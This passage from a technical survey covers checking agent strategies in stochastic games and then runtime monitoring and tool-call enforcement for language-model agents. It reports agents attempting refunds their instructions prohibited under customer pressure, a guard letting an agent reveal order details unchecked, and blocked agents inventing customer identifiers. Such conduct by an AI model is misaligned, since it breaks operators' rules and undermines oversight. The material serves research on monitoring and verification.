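| Capture, two intruders | both intruders 0.969 (0.8) | guard 0.030 (0.05) |
| Coins | 0.507 and 0.503 (0.4 each) | none |
| Stag Hunt | both players 1.000 (0.9) | none |
| Commons Harvest | 0.817 (0.8) | 0.608 (0.7), 0.001 (0.3), 0.005 (0.2) |
| Territory | 0.923 (0.25) | 0.054 (0.2) |

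In total, 12 of the 20 agents met their thresholds. Some of the others may have failed because their training was short. Training for Commons Harvest was limited to about 200,000 steps, or only 200 full-length plays.

The perfect score on Stag Hunt also depends on how the formula defines success. The task is called "Sustained Stag", but the formula requires only that both players choose Stag twice in a row and then make matching choices until the end. Two players who choose Stag in the first two rounds and Hare in every later round satisfy it.

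### Why an equilibrium can miss a threshold

An equilibrium does not guarantee that any agent does well. In the capture task with one intruder, Adalat and colleagues calculated that a skilled intruder can limit the guard's success probability to about 0.13. If neither player can gain more than 0.05 by deviating, the guard succeeds with probability at most 0.18, so more training cannot bring it to its threshold of 0.3.

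The guard's actual rate was 0.000, but it could also have guaranteed itself about 0.13 because the two players in this task have opposite goals. The learned strategies were therefore not within 0.05 of an equilibrium, although the researchers' limited search for better responses found no improvement.

The researchers' version of Nash-Q picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, which may leave an agent below its threshold even when another equilibrium meets every threshold. Suppose two agents each need at least 0.5, and the game has one equilibrium with payoffs of 0.95 and 0.30 and another with 0.60 for each. The algorithm picks the first because its total is higher (1.25 versus 1.20), so the second agent misses its threshold. A principal who needs a minimum payoff for a particular agent has to build it into the selection or check it afterwards.

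### The opponent met in training

A learned strategy depends on the opponents the agent has played. Suppose the courier has to deliver both parcels, and the interceptor in the simulator never moves. The courier can learn to keep trying to reach door 2 until it gets there, then return and deliver parcel 1. In training, this succeeds with probability one. Against an interceptor that hurries to door 2, the same strategy delivers both parcels with probability 0.896 and ends in capture with probability 0.104. The principal could not have learned of this risk from the training record, because the courier never met a moving interceptor.

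Training against an opponent that also learns helps only if that opponent learns well and has the right goal. In Adalat and colleagues' tasks, every opponent pursues its own goal, which may not be to harm the agent. Minimax-Q trains the opponent to harm the agent, but if training stops early, the opponent may not have found its most damaging moves.

An opponent can also keep the agent from learning the game. Asadi and colleagues describe a game in which the opponent moves first and has one move that lets the agent win immediately. A sensible opponent would never use this move in real play, but in training it can use the move every time, so the agent never sees the rest of the game. Asadi and colleagues therefore conclude that no learning method can give a PAC guarantee if the opponent is already adversarial during training. Their own guarantee requires both players to explore the game together.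 An engineer can arrange this in a simulator by controlling both players, but a courier that learns on the road can't expect a real interceptor to cooperate.

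## Checking a finished strategy against its specification

A strategy's results against the opponents it met in training are weak evidence of how it will do against others. An engineer with a model of the game can compute how badly the strategy could do, while one with only a simulator can estimate how well it does against particular opponents. Either way, the engineer still has to check whether the model or simulator matches the real task.

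### Computing the worst reply

The courier that trained with an interceptor that never moved keeps trying to reach door 2 until it gets there, then returns to the depot and delivers parcel 1. Once the engineer fixes this strategy, only the interceptor still has choices to make. Phalakarn and Hasuo (2026) explain in *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* that fixing one player's strategy turns a stochastic game into a Markov decision process, a model with one decision-maker and chance, and that existing methods can then find the other player's best reply.

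For the courier, a few lines of arithmetic are enough. The table gives the highest probability of capture that the interceptor can bring about from each state:

| Interceptor's distance from door 2 | Courier at depot, parcel 2 not delivered | Courier at door 2, parcel 2 delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 (already captured) |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.008 |

If the courier is at door 2 and the interceptor is one step away, the interceptor advances and captures the courier if the courier's next move fails, which has probability 0.2. From two steps away, the interceptor captures the courier only if two of the courier's moves fail in a row. If the courier is still at the depot when the interceptor is one step from the door, the interceptor can go to the door and wait, because this courier never gives up.

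At the start, an interceptor that advances gets 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.104, while one that waits a step gets about 0.027. The calculation finds the advancing strategy without anyone having to think of it first.

If the strategy uses memory, the engineer adds that memory to the state. If it randomises, its random choices become part of the transition probabilities, so simultaneous moves cause no extra difficulty. This makes checking a given strategy easier than finding a good one.

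Checking a strategy against a ranking takes several runs, one for each increasing set of outcomes, such as "both parcels" and "any delivery". Each run gives the lowest probability the opponent can force for that set. The worst-case opponent may differ between runs, so the results are separate guarantees and don't describe a single lottery.

### PRISM-games and its logic

Software that does such calculations is called a probabilistic model checker. The best-known one for games is PRISM-games. *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (Šimaitis, 2013) presented it as an extension of the older model checker PRISM. The user describes each component by its variables and the commands that change them with given probabilities. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), the tool then builds the whole game, checks it against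 a formula, and can export the resulting strategies for simulation or further checks.

The formulas belong to a logic called rPATL, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. It combines statements about what a group of players can enforce with statements about probabilities. For example,

⟨⟨courier⟩⟩ P≥0.95 [F d2]

means that the courier has a strategy that delivers parcel 2 with probability at least 0.95, whatever the interceptor does. This is true, because the courier can guarantee 0.96. With 0.97 in place of 0.95 it would be false. All the players outside the brackets count as one opponent, so checking such a formula essentially reduces to solving a two-player game, as *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) points out.

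The formula is true if some good strategy exists, whether or not the courier uses one. To check a finished strategy, the engineer has to build it into the model, then compute the highest probability with which the interceptor can make c true. For the courier above, that probability is 0.104.

rPATL compares a probability with a number, and some requirements compare two strategies instead. Gerlach, Löding and Ábrahám (2025), in *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)*, propose a logic for turn-based games that can do this. One of their formulas requires a strategy that does at least as well as every alternative against every opponent. That is very close to the overly strong definition of "non-dominated" that Kulkarni and colleagues printed in 2025, so a tool for this logic could show in which games such a strategy exists. Checking formulas of the new logic is undecidable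 in general, but it becomes decidable if the strategies have bounded memory.

### When to trust the computed number

For larger games, model checkers usually use value iteration. The program starts by giving the target the value 1 and every other state the value 0. It then repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the values of its successors, taking the best move for the agent where the agent chooses and the worst for the agent where the opponent chooses. The values rise towards the true probabilities but may never reach them, so the program has to stop at some point.

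A common rule is to stop when two successive rounds give almost the same values, but those values can still be far from correct. Suppose a courier robot keeps trying to reach a door. Each try succeeds with probability 0.0000001, breaks the robot with the same probability, and otherwise changes nothing. The true probability of arriving is 0.5, but the first round only raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0000001. A program that stops when the change is below 0.000001 would stop there and report a probability of almost zero.

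The remedy is to compute an upper bound as well. It starts at 1 for every state that can reach the target, and it falls with each round. The program stops only when the two bounds are as close as the user asked. In the example, they are still almost 1 apart after the first round, so the program continues. It would need about 69 million rounds to bring them within a millionth of each other, but the answer would be correct to that precision.

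A simple upper bound can get stuck above the true value. *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two states, s and t. From s the agent can only go to t. At t it can go back to s or take a gamble that reaches the target, reaches a dead end or leaves it at t, each with probability one third. If the agent keeps taking the gamble, it reaches the target with probability 0.5. But the upper bound for t stays at 1 because the agent can go back to s, and the upper bound for s stays at 1 because s leads to t.

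The program has to detect that circling between s and t forever never reaches the target. It can then lower both bounds to the value of the best exit, which is 2/3 after one round, then 5/9, then 14/27, and so on towards 0.5. In a game with one player, it can merge s and t into one place, but this may fail with two players because the opponent may control some of the exits and places on the same circle can have different values. Kelmendi and colleagues gave the first method that handles this for games where one player tries to reach a target.

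The problem also occurs in practice. In *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives*, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2023) write that even the most widely used model checkers could return arbitrarily wrong results, and they extend the two-sided method to total and long-run average rewards. In *Playing Games with your PET*, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2024) compared their own two-sided tool, PET2, with others on turn-based games. PRISM-games and Tempest both returned several wrong answers. Tempest was wrong in 6 of the 13 cases with a known reference value, and in one of them it returned 0.0003 instead of 0.481. Two-sided iteration for parity goals, which cover all of LTL, became available only in 2026, with Phalakarn and Hasuo's algorithm.

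Tool support is better for checking a finished strategy, because only the opponent still makes choices. According to Meggendorfer and Weininger, practically all major model checkers have a two-sided method for problems with one decision-maker. The engineer should make sure the tool is using it.

### How large a game the tools can handle

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 comparison of tools on turn-based games. Each run had one processor core, 8 gigabytes of memory and ten minutes. The largest game that any tool solved had 17 million states. PRISM-games solved it in 111 seconds, using a compressed representation of the game and a stopping rule that does not guarantee precision. The largest game solved with guaranteed precision had 4.1 million states and took the fastest tool 153 seconds.

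Two drones on a 45-by-45 grid have 4.1 million joint positions, not counting parcels or the state of the automaton. But the number of states is only a rough guide to difficulty. Every tool that guaranteed its precision failed on a game with just 75,002 states, which was designed with many places to circle. Games with simultaneous moves take more computation, because the program has to solve a small optimisation problem for every state in every round. These figures are three years old, and PET2 was already solving turn-based games with millions of states within a minute in 2024.

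### Sampling when there is only a simulator

Without a model, the engineer can fix all the players' strategies, run many new plays and count how often the formula comes out true. Adalat and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to turn the count into a guarantee. If n independent plays give a success rate p̂, then with confidence 1 − δ the true probability lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of p̂. For 1,000 plays and 95% confidence, this margin is 0.043. A strategy that succeeds in all 1,000 plays therefore has a certified success probability of only 0.957.

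Hoeffding's inequality gives a needlessly loose bound when failures are rare. If every trial succeeds, we can instead calculate exactly how low the true success probability could be before that result became very unlikely. For example, if the true probability were 0.9963, 1,000 successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time.

| Plays, all successful | Certified by Hoeffding | Certified by the exact calculation |
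|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.864 | 0.964 |
| 1,000 | 0.957 | 0.9963 |
| 10,000 | 0.986 | 0.9996 |

A principal who asked for 99.9% would need about 3,700 plays without a failure under the exact calculation, or 1.8 million under Hoeffding's inequality. No amount of sampling can certify probability one, so only a proof about a model can confirm an almost-sure guarantee.

Adalat and colleagues certify a threshold only if the whole interval lies above it. If the threshold falls inside the interval, the result is inconclusive rather than a failure. In their Coins task, one player succeeded in 50.3% of plays on average and needed 40%. The average interval ran from 46.0% to 54.6%, and they certified the threshold in all five training runs.

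In Commons Harvest, the most successful player averaged 81.7% against a required 80%. The interval around that average runs from 77.4% to 86.0%, so the result is inconclusive because the interval includes 80%. If the observed rate stayed at 81.7%, it would take about 6,400 plays to bring the margin of error below the 1.7-point gap between the average and the requirement. The engineer has to fix the number of plays in advance, since someone who keeps adding plays until the strategy passes will eventually pass some strategies that should fail.

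But the average combines five runs, each of which produced its own strategies, and three of them passed for this player. The test they passed was stricter than the interval above, with a margin of 0.050, because it covered all four players at once. A run needed a success rate of at least 0.85 to pass, so the other two can have averaged no more than about 0.77. An engineer who can choose which strategy to deploy should check the runs separately and use a strategy from one that passed.

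The same is true of some players whose averages are far below the threshold. In Territory, one player averaged 5.4% against a threshold of 20% but passed in one run. Its success rate in that run must have been at least 24.7%, so the other four runs averaged below 1%.

When several strategies are tested and the best scorer is chosen, its score tends to overstate how well it performs. For example, if 20 strategies each have a true success rate of 80% and each gets 1,000 test plays, the highest score will typically be about 82% by luck. Adalat and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing a strategy with one set of plays and measuring its success rate with a new set.

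Each such certificate holds only for the opponents used in the test. The courier that trained with a motionless interceptor would succeed in all 1,000 test plays against that interceptor and receive a certificate of 0.957, but it delivers both parcels with probability 0.896 when the interceptor hurries. The gap can be much larger, as it was for the drones in the *STLGame* experiments.

### Searching for a better reply

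An engineer can look for dangerous opponents without a model by training an opponent. They freeze the agent's strategy, let the opponent keep learning against it and measure how much the opponent gains. Adalat and colleagues do this for each player in turn and add up the gains, counting any loss as zero. The total would be zero if the players were in equilibrium and the search and measurements were perfect.

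A large gain on enough new plays is good evidence that a better reply exists, because the search has found one. Finding no gain is much weaker evidence that none exists, since the search may have been too short or used a learning method that can't find a better reply. In the one-intruder capture task, the search missed the guard's better strategy, probably because a guard that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from in further training.

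The searches were short. In both games, each player had 1,536 further steps of training, equal to six plays of Coins or about one and a half full-length plays of Commons Harvest.

The measurements were also too noisy to show that the players in Commons Harvest were far from equilibrium, even though their total gain of 0.206 is well above the tolerance of 0.05. The researchers measured each gain on only 32 plays. With four players, the margin of error at that sample size is 0.56. Counting losses as zero also pushes the total up, because lucky results add to it and unlucky ones don't subtract from it. If the plays are independent, chance alone would produce a total of about 0.09 at this task's success rates, even if no player could gain anything.

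The total of 0.206 is therefore inconclusive about stability, as is the seemingly reassuring 0.044 in Coins, where the margin is 0.52. Reducing the margin to 0.05 for four players would take about 4,100 plays per player. Even a precise total could be misread, because the tolerance applies to each player separately. Two players who could each gain 0.03 are both within the tolerance, even though their total gain is 0.06, which exceeds it.

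### Checking the model

A model checker's result is guaranteed only for the model it checked. An almost-sure result, such as the courier's arrival at door 1 after enough retries, still holds if the model's failure rate is wrong, but may not hold if the model is missing a transition.

Suppose each try at door 1 also has a 0.01 chance of a permanent breakdown, which the engineer left out of the model. A try then succeeds with probability 0.8, ends in a breakdown with probability 0.01 and changes nothing with probability 0.19. The courier eventually arrives with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.01) = 0.988. The proof of almost-sure success was correct for the engineer's model, which didn't include breakdowns.

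An omission like this matters more when the agent runs the risk more often. The courier needs 1.25 tries on average, so it loses little. A patrol robot with a one in ten thousand chance of breaking down at each step has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps without a breakdown.

If the model includes the breakdown, the courier can no longer deliver anything with probability one, so the best rank it can guarantee falls from 1 to 2, "nothing delivered, no capture". It already has that rank before it moves, so the algorithm may return a strategy that never leaves the depot. This gives an engineer who wants a useful courier from the rank method a reason to leave the breakdown out. It would be better to keep it in and ask for a probability, such as 98%, instead of certainty.

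When the exact probabilities are uncertain, the engineer can give ranges. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to models in which each transition probability lies in an interval. The method treats nature as an extra player that picks the most damaging values. For two players with opposite goals, this takes about as much computing time as using exact probabilities.

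Suppose the engineer knows only that the courier's moves succeed with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. The worst-case chance that the learned courier delivers both parcels against a hurrying interceptor is then 0.784 instead of 0.896. Equilibria are more fragile under this uncertainty because, as He and Parker point out, every model within the intervals can have an equilibrium even when no single set of strategies is an equilibrium in all of them.

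The method requires every model within the intervals to have the same possible transitions, so each transition is either excluded or has a lower bound above zero. If the engineer leaves out the breakdown, widening the other intervals doesn't add it. Test data can't justify leaving it out, because after 1,000 tries without a breakdown the true rate could still be as high as 0.0037. The engineer can instead include a breakdown with a range from nearly zero to 0.0037, and the courier that retries at door 1 then arrives with a probability of at least 0.995. The engineer can do this only for failures that somebody has thought of.

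The labelling function is part of the model too. A model checker and a simulator count a delivery whenever d1 is true, so neither can detect that the sensor reports d1 at the garden gate. To find this error, someone has to compare the sensor's reports with real deliveries, for example by asking customers whether their parcels arrived.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its world models

Some researchers want to use this kind of proof for AI systems far more general than a courier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For the courier, these are the game, the formulas or preference automaton, and the model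 checker.

The main criticism of such proofs concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that they are about symbols rather than the physical world, and that nobody can build and measure a model detailed enough to rule out the threats people worry about most. The breakdown example is a small case of this, since the courier failed even though the proof was correct.

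Supporters of the proposal reply that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow every outcome that the evidence leaves open, for example by using intervals instead of exact probabilities. They add that software can monitor the running system and switch to a safe fallback when events no longer fit the model.

This approach handles wrong numbers well but missing events only partly, because caution weakens the guarantee. Suppose the engineer adds the possibility that a parked lorry blocks the road to door 1. If the model gives a blockage a fixed probability on each try, the courier still arrives eventually. If the engineer has no figure and assumes the worst, the lorry can stay there forever, and the guaranteed probability of delivering parcel 1 drops to zero. Restoring a useful guarantee requires assuming a limit on how long or how often the road is blocked, and the proof can't show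 whether that assumption is true.

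## Testing whether language-model agents follow stated rules and preferences

The courier's planner computes a strategy from the principal's formulas, so an engineer can check it before the courier leaves the depot. A language-model agent, such as a customer-service assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds, receives its goals as text. No algorithm derives its behaviour from that text, and its neural network is far too large for a model checker. An engineer therefore has to observe the agent's behaviour to find out whether it follows its instructions.

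Rules are easier to test than preferences. A tester can see from a log of the agent's actions that it broke a rule, but can only infer a preference from the choices the agent makes when its goals conflict.

### Monitoring by formula progression

A runtime monitor reads the facts at each step while the agent works, and reports when the agent has broken a rule. One kind of monitor uses formula progression, which can also build the automaton for a formula. After every step, it rewrites what the rest of the trace must satisfy by these rules:

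| Formula before the step | Formula after the step |
|---|---|
| p (a basic fact) | true if p holds at this step, otherwise false |
| X φ | φ |
| F φ | (φ rewritten) ∨ F φ |
| G φ | (φ rewritten) ∧ G φ |
| φ U ψ | (ψ rewritten) ∨ ((φ rewritten) ∧ φ U ψ) |

"Not", "and" and "or" stay where they are while the monitor rewrites the parts they connect.

Suppose a shop allows at most one refund per order. As a formula, this is G(refund → ¬X F refund), meaning that no refund has another one after it. Here is the monitor at work on three steps:

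| Step | Agent's action | Is "refund" true? | Formula that remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | looks up the order | no | G(refund → ¬X F refund) | undecided |
| 2 | refunds the order | yes | G ¬refund | undecided |
| 3 | refunds it again | yes | false | violated |

At step 1 there is no refund, so the implication holds and only the original formula remains. At step 2 the agent issues a refund, so the implication reduces to ¬F refund, which is equivalent to G ¬refund. The monitor can then drop the original formula, because any trace without further refunds satisfies it. At step 3 the agent issues another refund, which violates G ¬refund.

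Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use this method to audit language-model agents. They prefer it to an automaton built in advance because an engineer can read the remaining formula and can add or remove rules without rebuilding anything. If the labelling function makes no mistakes, the monitor never reports a violation that did not happen, but it can miss one. For example, no trace satisfies F refund ∧ G ¬refund, but as long as the agent makes no refund, the rewriting rules leave this formula unchanged and the verdict stays "undecided".

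The monitor checks rules written in the infinite-trace logic, in which some rules can't fail on any finite log. One of the paper's own examples is the rule that the agent must eventually pay every valid invoice. Payment could still come after the log ends, so the monitor would never report an unpaid invoice. LTLf avoids this when the log covers a finished task, because any "eventually" that remains at the end of the trace counts as false and any "always" as true.

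### Language models as compliance judges

Many developers instead give the log and the rules to a second language model and ask it to list the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this method with one where a language model only labels the events and the monitor does the temporal reasoning.

The logs came from language-model agents in three simulated worlds. In a delivery task from a planning competition, one truck had to deliver 20 packages under 27 rules, such as "package 2 before package 1" and "load package 1 at most once". The competition treats many of these rules as preferences that a plan may violate, but the agents had to follow them all, so the study doesn't test how an agent handles ranked preferences. In a cooking game, the agent had to examine each item right after taking it and stay in the kitchen. In a science game, one rule required an agent that opened a door to go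 through it at the next step.

The researchers evaluated each auditing method over 40 runs and gave it an F1 score, which combines the share of its reports that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. The monitor scored highest in all three worlds. Even with a small model as its labeller, it beat the largest models acting as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges still scored lower when given examples of compliant and non-compliant behaviour. Giving them the true facts at every step did not reliably help either, which suggests that the difficulty lay in tracking the order and timing of events rather than in recognising them.

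The scoring favours the monitor. The "correct" verdicts came from the same monitor with perfect labels, so the labels were its only possible source of error. The monitor restarts each rule after a violation. In the refund example, it would report the second refund, start afresh and treat a third refund as the first, so a judge that sensibly flagged the third would be marked wrong. The study doesn't report how often such cases occurred, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

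The labels are also a weak point in practice. Labelling accuracy was 98% or 99% in the science game and between 87% and 99% in the cooking game, but only 77% to 79% in the delivery task. A 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the delivery task, so a larger labeller would not have solved the problem. The guarantee against false alarms assumes perfect labels, and even 98% accuracy may be too low for a long log. If errors are independent, the chance of labelling one fact correctly at every one of 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%.

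To study the judges' temporal reasoning by itself, the researchers wrote artificial logs with lines such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". The models had to say whether one event occurred and another followed at some later step. Half the logs satisfied the condition, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The task was easy when the two events were next to each other. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about 10 steps apart, and their accuracy fell close to chance as the gap approached 1,000 steps. The strongest models stayed accurate on this simple pattern but got worse with distance when the pattern had 16 alternative branches. Accuracy also fell when the models had to check up to 20 rules at once or when each step described more objects. Neither more precise English nor adding the formula reliably helped.

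The models had to answer without tools. A current agent could write a short program to check the log, in effect building its own monitor, but Alamdari and colleagues leave that option to future work. They also tried intervening when a violation was predicted, before it happened. For every combination of model and world, at least one kind of intervention lowered the violation rate without a significant loss in task performance.

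### Blocking a forbidden action before it happens

An auditor who finds an improper refund in a log is too late to stop it. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a system called Agent-C that checks each tool call, such as a database query or a refund, before the agent can carry it out. Developers write rules with words such as "before" and "after", and the system translates them into first-order logic. It then proceeds as follows:

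1. The language model proposes a tool call.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts the rules mention, such as who placed the order.
3. A logic solver checks whether the history would still comply with the rules if the call were added.
4. If it would, the call goes ahead. If not, the model has to propose another.
5. After a set number of failed attempts, the agent gets an error message instead.

One rule requires the agent to successfully look up an order's owner by email before opening the order. DynaGuard, a guard based on a second language model, let an agent reveal an order's details without any such lookup.

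The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Some simulated customers tried to get around the rules. One asked for a refund to PayPal instead of the original card and threatened to complain if refused. On its own, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund although its instructions prohibited it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

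| Model | Guard | Compliance with the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | none | 83.7% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 70.6% |

Open-weight models complied 38% of the time on average without a guard. Compliance rose to 74% with DynaGuard, 82% with the rule-based system AgentSpec, and 100% with Agent-C. Qwen3-32B completed 26% of the shop tasks within the rules without a guard, 10% with DynaGuard, 37% with AgentSpec, and 53% with Agent-C.

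Agent-C blocks every call that the solver rejects, so the 100% figures are not very surprising. They show that the software works, but they measure compliance only with the rules as written. For instance, anyone who knows a customer's email address would satisfy the identification rule. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, since it suggests that making the agent look for a permitted call can help it complete the task.

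Rules about what must happen later are harder to enforce. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C can't make the model close the last one. If the model ends the session before doing something a rule requires, Agent-C records that the run may not comply. No monitor can do much better, because blocking actions doesn't make the model take the required one.

Enforcement also adds overhead. With an open-weight model, the software can go back to the start of a rejected call and regenerate only that call. Commercial providers don't give access to the probabilities this requires, so the software has to send the whole prompt again, and the amount of text to process grows with each attempt. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, the work on Agent-C does not quantify this overhead. The review compares the overhead of six enforcement systems, and only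 AgentSpec's is given in units of time (milliseconds per rule).

The review also describes a different system, tested on τ-bench with two open-weight models. It blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the system blocked one approach, the agents tried others, often with invented customer identifiers. Agent-C's better results may be due to its requesting a permitted alternative, but the two studies also used different models and rules, so comparing them can't confirm this.

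*Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates the certainty of the evidence as "very low" for seven of the field's nine main claims, including the claim that enforcement achieves full compliance. This rating means that further studies would probably produce substantially different figures. Existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and there is little work on multiple interacting agents, probabilities or deliberate attacks. Only one of the 38 studies uses a probabilistic model. Its system, ProbGuard, learns from past runs how likely the current state is to lead to a violation. In a household task, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while the agent still completed 80% of its tasks.

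Checking one action at a time can also miss harm that depends on an opponent's move. Suppose a monitor enforces G ¬c, "never be captured", and the courier is at the depot when the interceptor is one step from door 2. Setting out for door 2 does not itself break the rule, so the monitor allows it, and the interceptor may then capture the courier on arrival. The rank method deletes this move in advance because it has a model of what the interceptor can do. A monitor needs such a model too to prevent this kind of harm.

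### Inferring preferences from play

A principal may also want to know how an agent trades one goal against another. The agent's answers to direct questions may not match its behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences from the agent's choices in games. The paper's Preference-Behavior Model simultaneously estimates how imperfectly the agent chooses, which avoids treating every mistake as a preference.

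The model gives each outcome a value:

U = [m((1 − a)X + aY) − q|X − Y| + vE] / 10

X is the agent's own payoff, Y is its partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and v express how much the agent cares about money, equality and the environment, with m + |q| + v = 1. A negative q means the agent likes inequality. The number a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's payoff, so an agent with a = 0 puts all of that weight on its own payoff.

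Five more numbers describe how the agent chooses: how reliably it picks the higher-value option, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it picks at random.

Varying the payoffs can help separate an agent's preferences from its mistakes when a single situation cannot. In a simplified example, an agent can keep a token, or give it up and get back 0.6 while its partner receives 0.8. Suppose the agent cares only about monetary payoffs, possibly including its partner's, and gives up the token 31% of the time. It might be selfish and rather careless (a = 0), or slightly generous and more careful (a = 1/6). With suitable values for carefulness, both explanations predict 31%. If the partner's gain rises from 0.8 to 2, a selfish agent should still give 31% of the time, because it doesn't care about that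 gain. A generous agent should now give 50% of the time, because it values giving and keeping equally.

Abels and colleagues used three games of one to five rounds, each with 500 combinations of payoffs, partners and other settings. In the public goods game, contributing costs the player money but benefits the partner. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose money if they contribute too little. In the common-pool game, the players draw on a shared resource that can collapse. The agents were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each partner followed a fixed rule, such as copying the agent's last move, and the agent's prompt included that rule.

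When the agents were not told what to value, their questionnaire answers differed greatly from how they played. In the questionnaires, which were 15 sets of one-off choices taken from or modelled on behavioural economics, they gave their partner's payoff about as much weight as their own and gave considerable weight to the environment. In all three games, however, the estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. The difference remained in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning over several rounds can't be the whole explanation.

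The researchers then gave the agents 23 different sets of priorities in plain English, each corresponding to known weights. They compared the intended weights with the estimates:

| Weight | Intended | Average estimate from games | Average estimate from questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share (a) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Partner's share (a) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Equality (q) | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
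| Money (m) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money (m) | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money (m) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The agents followed extreme instructions well in the games but hardly distinguished a money weight of one third from one of one half. Agents told to care only about the environment also behaved differently across games, with an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game, and only 0.42 in the common-pool game. Part of that drop may arise because taking less from the shared resource can both protect the environment and raise the agent's own earnings, so the same choice fits either motive.

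The estimates help predict choices, which suggests that they are more than noise. The full model predicted choices in held-out situations better than a model that fixed the preferences at their intended values and fitted only the imperfections, and better than one that estimated preferences but assumed nearly perfect choices.

To test transfer, the researchers fitted the model in one game and used it unchanged to predict play in another. In most cases, it predicted the agent's choice at least as often as a benchmark that knew the intended preferences and assumed perfect play. It did slightly worse than the benchmark on Qwen's choices in the common-pool game, and on Muse's choices in the public goods game when the model had been fitted in the common-pool game. Models fitted in the collective-risk game best predicted play in the other two. A principal who can't see an agent's instructions could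 therefore learn something useful by watching the agent in a related task, though all three games share the same kinds of outcome.

The Preference-Behavior Model gives every outcome a single number, so it can't detect when an agent treats two outcomes as incomparable. Suppose an agent correctly treats delivering medicine and delivering court papers this way. It may pick either one, and bringing the medicine slightly earlier need not change its choice. The model can only represent this as careless choice between outcomes of similar value. A better test would also ask the agent to choose between early and late medicine. A careless agent would sometimes choose the late delivery, whereas one that treats medicine and papers as incomparable would always choose the early one and still pick freely between medicine and papers.

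### Do actions fit stated beliefs?

Telling the agent its partner's rule removes most of the uncertainty about what the partner will do. A real opponent doesn't reveal its plans, so an agent with the right preferences can still fail because it mispredicts the opponent. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) looks for this kind of failure in five small two-player, zero-sum games with hidden information. Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice involve chance. The other two are the bidding game Goofspiel and a version of the board game Hex with hidden moves.

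At every decision, the language model chose an action, and a separate prompt then asked for its belief about what the opponent was hiding. Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king, shows how the scoring works. Suppose the model holds the queen and the opponent bets. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 if the opponent has the jack and loses 2 if it has the king. If p is the probability of a jack, calling has an expected value of 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2, which is better than the −1 from folding whenever p is above 1/4.

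A model that reports a probability of 0.4 that the opponent has the jack should therefore call, since calling is worth −0.4. If it folds, its action doesn't fit its stated belief. The belief may also be wrong. If the opponent bluffs at the equilibrium rate, the probability that it has the jack after betting is 1/4. The study measures the error as the amount of probability that would have to move to correct the belief, which is 0.15 here.

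The study tested Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo 12B, which are small by current standards, against four kinds of opponent. When the models had no memory of earlier hands, the average error in their beliefs was between 0.25 and 0.29. This was better than spreading the probability evenly over all possibilities, which would have given an error of about 0.34, but on average worse than a player who never updates its initial belief, whose error was between 0.17 and 0.23.

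The equilibrium belief isn't always the right standard. One opponent always bets, so its bet reveals nothing about its card. A player who keeps its initial belief is therefore correct, but the study would count that belief as an error.

The next table shows how often the models' actions were a best response to their own stated beliefs in the games with chance. The figures in brackets are for choosing at random:

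| Game | Qwen | Mistral | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 63% (50%) | 67% (50%) | 52% (50%) |
| Leduc poker | 62% (47%) | 55% (48%) | 58% (46%) |
| Liar's Dice | 44% (14%) | 18% (11%) | 9% (13%) |

Consistency scores need to be compared with chance. OLMo's 52% in Kuhn poker, for example, is hardly better than a coin toss.

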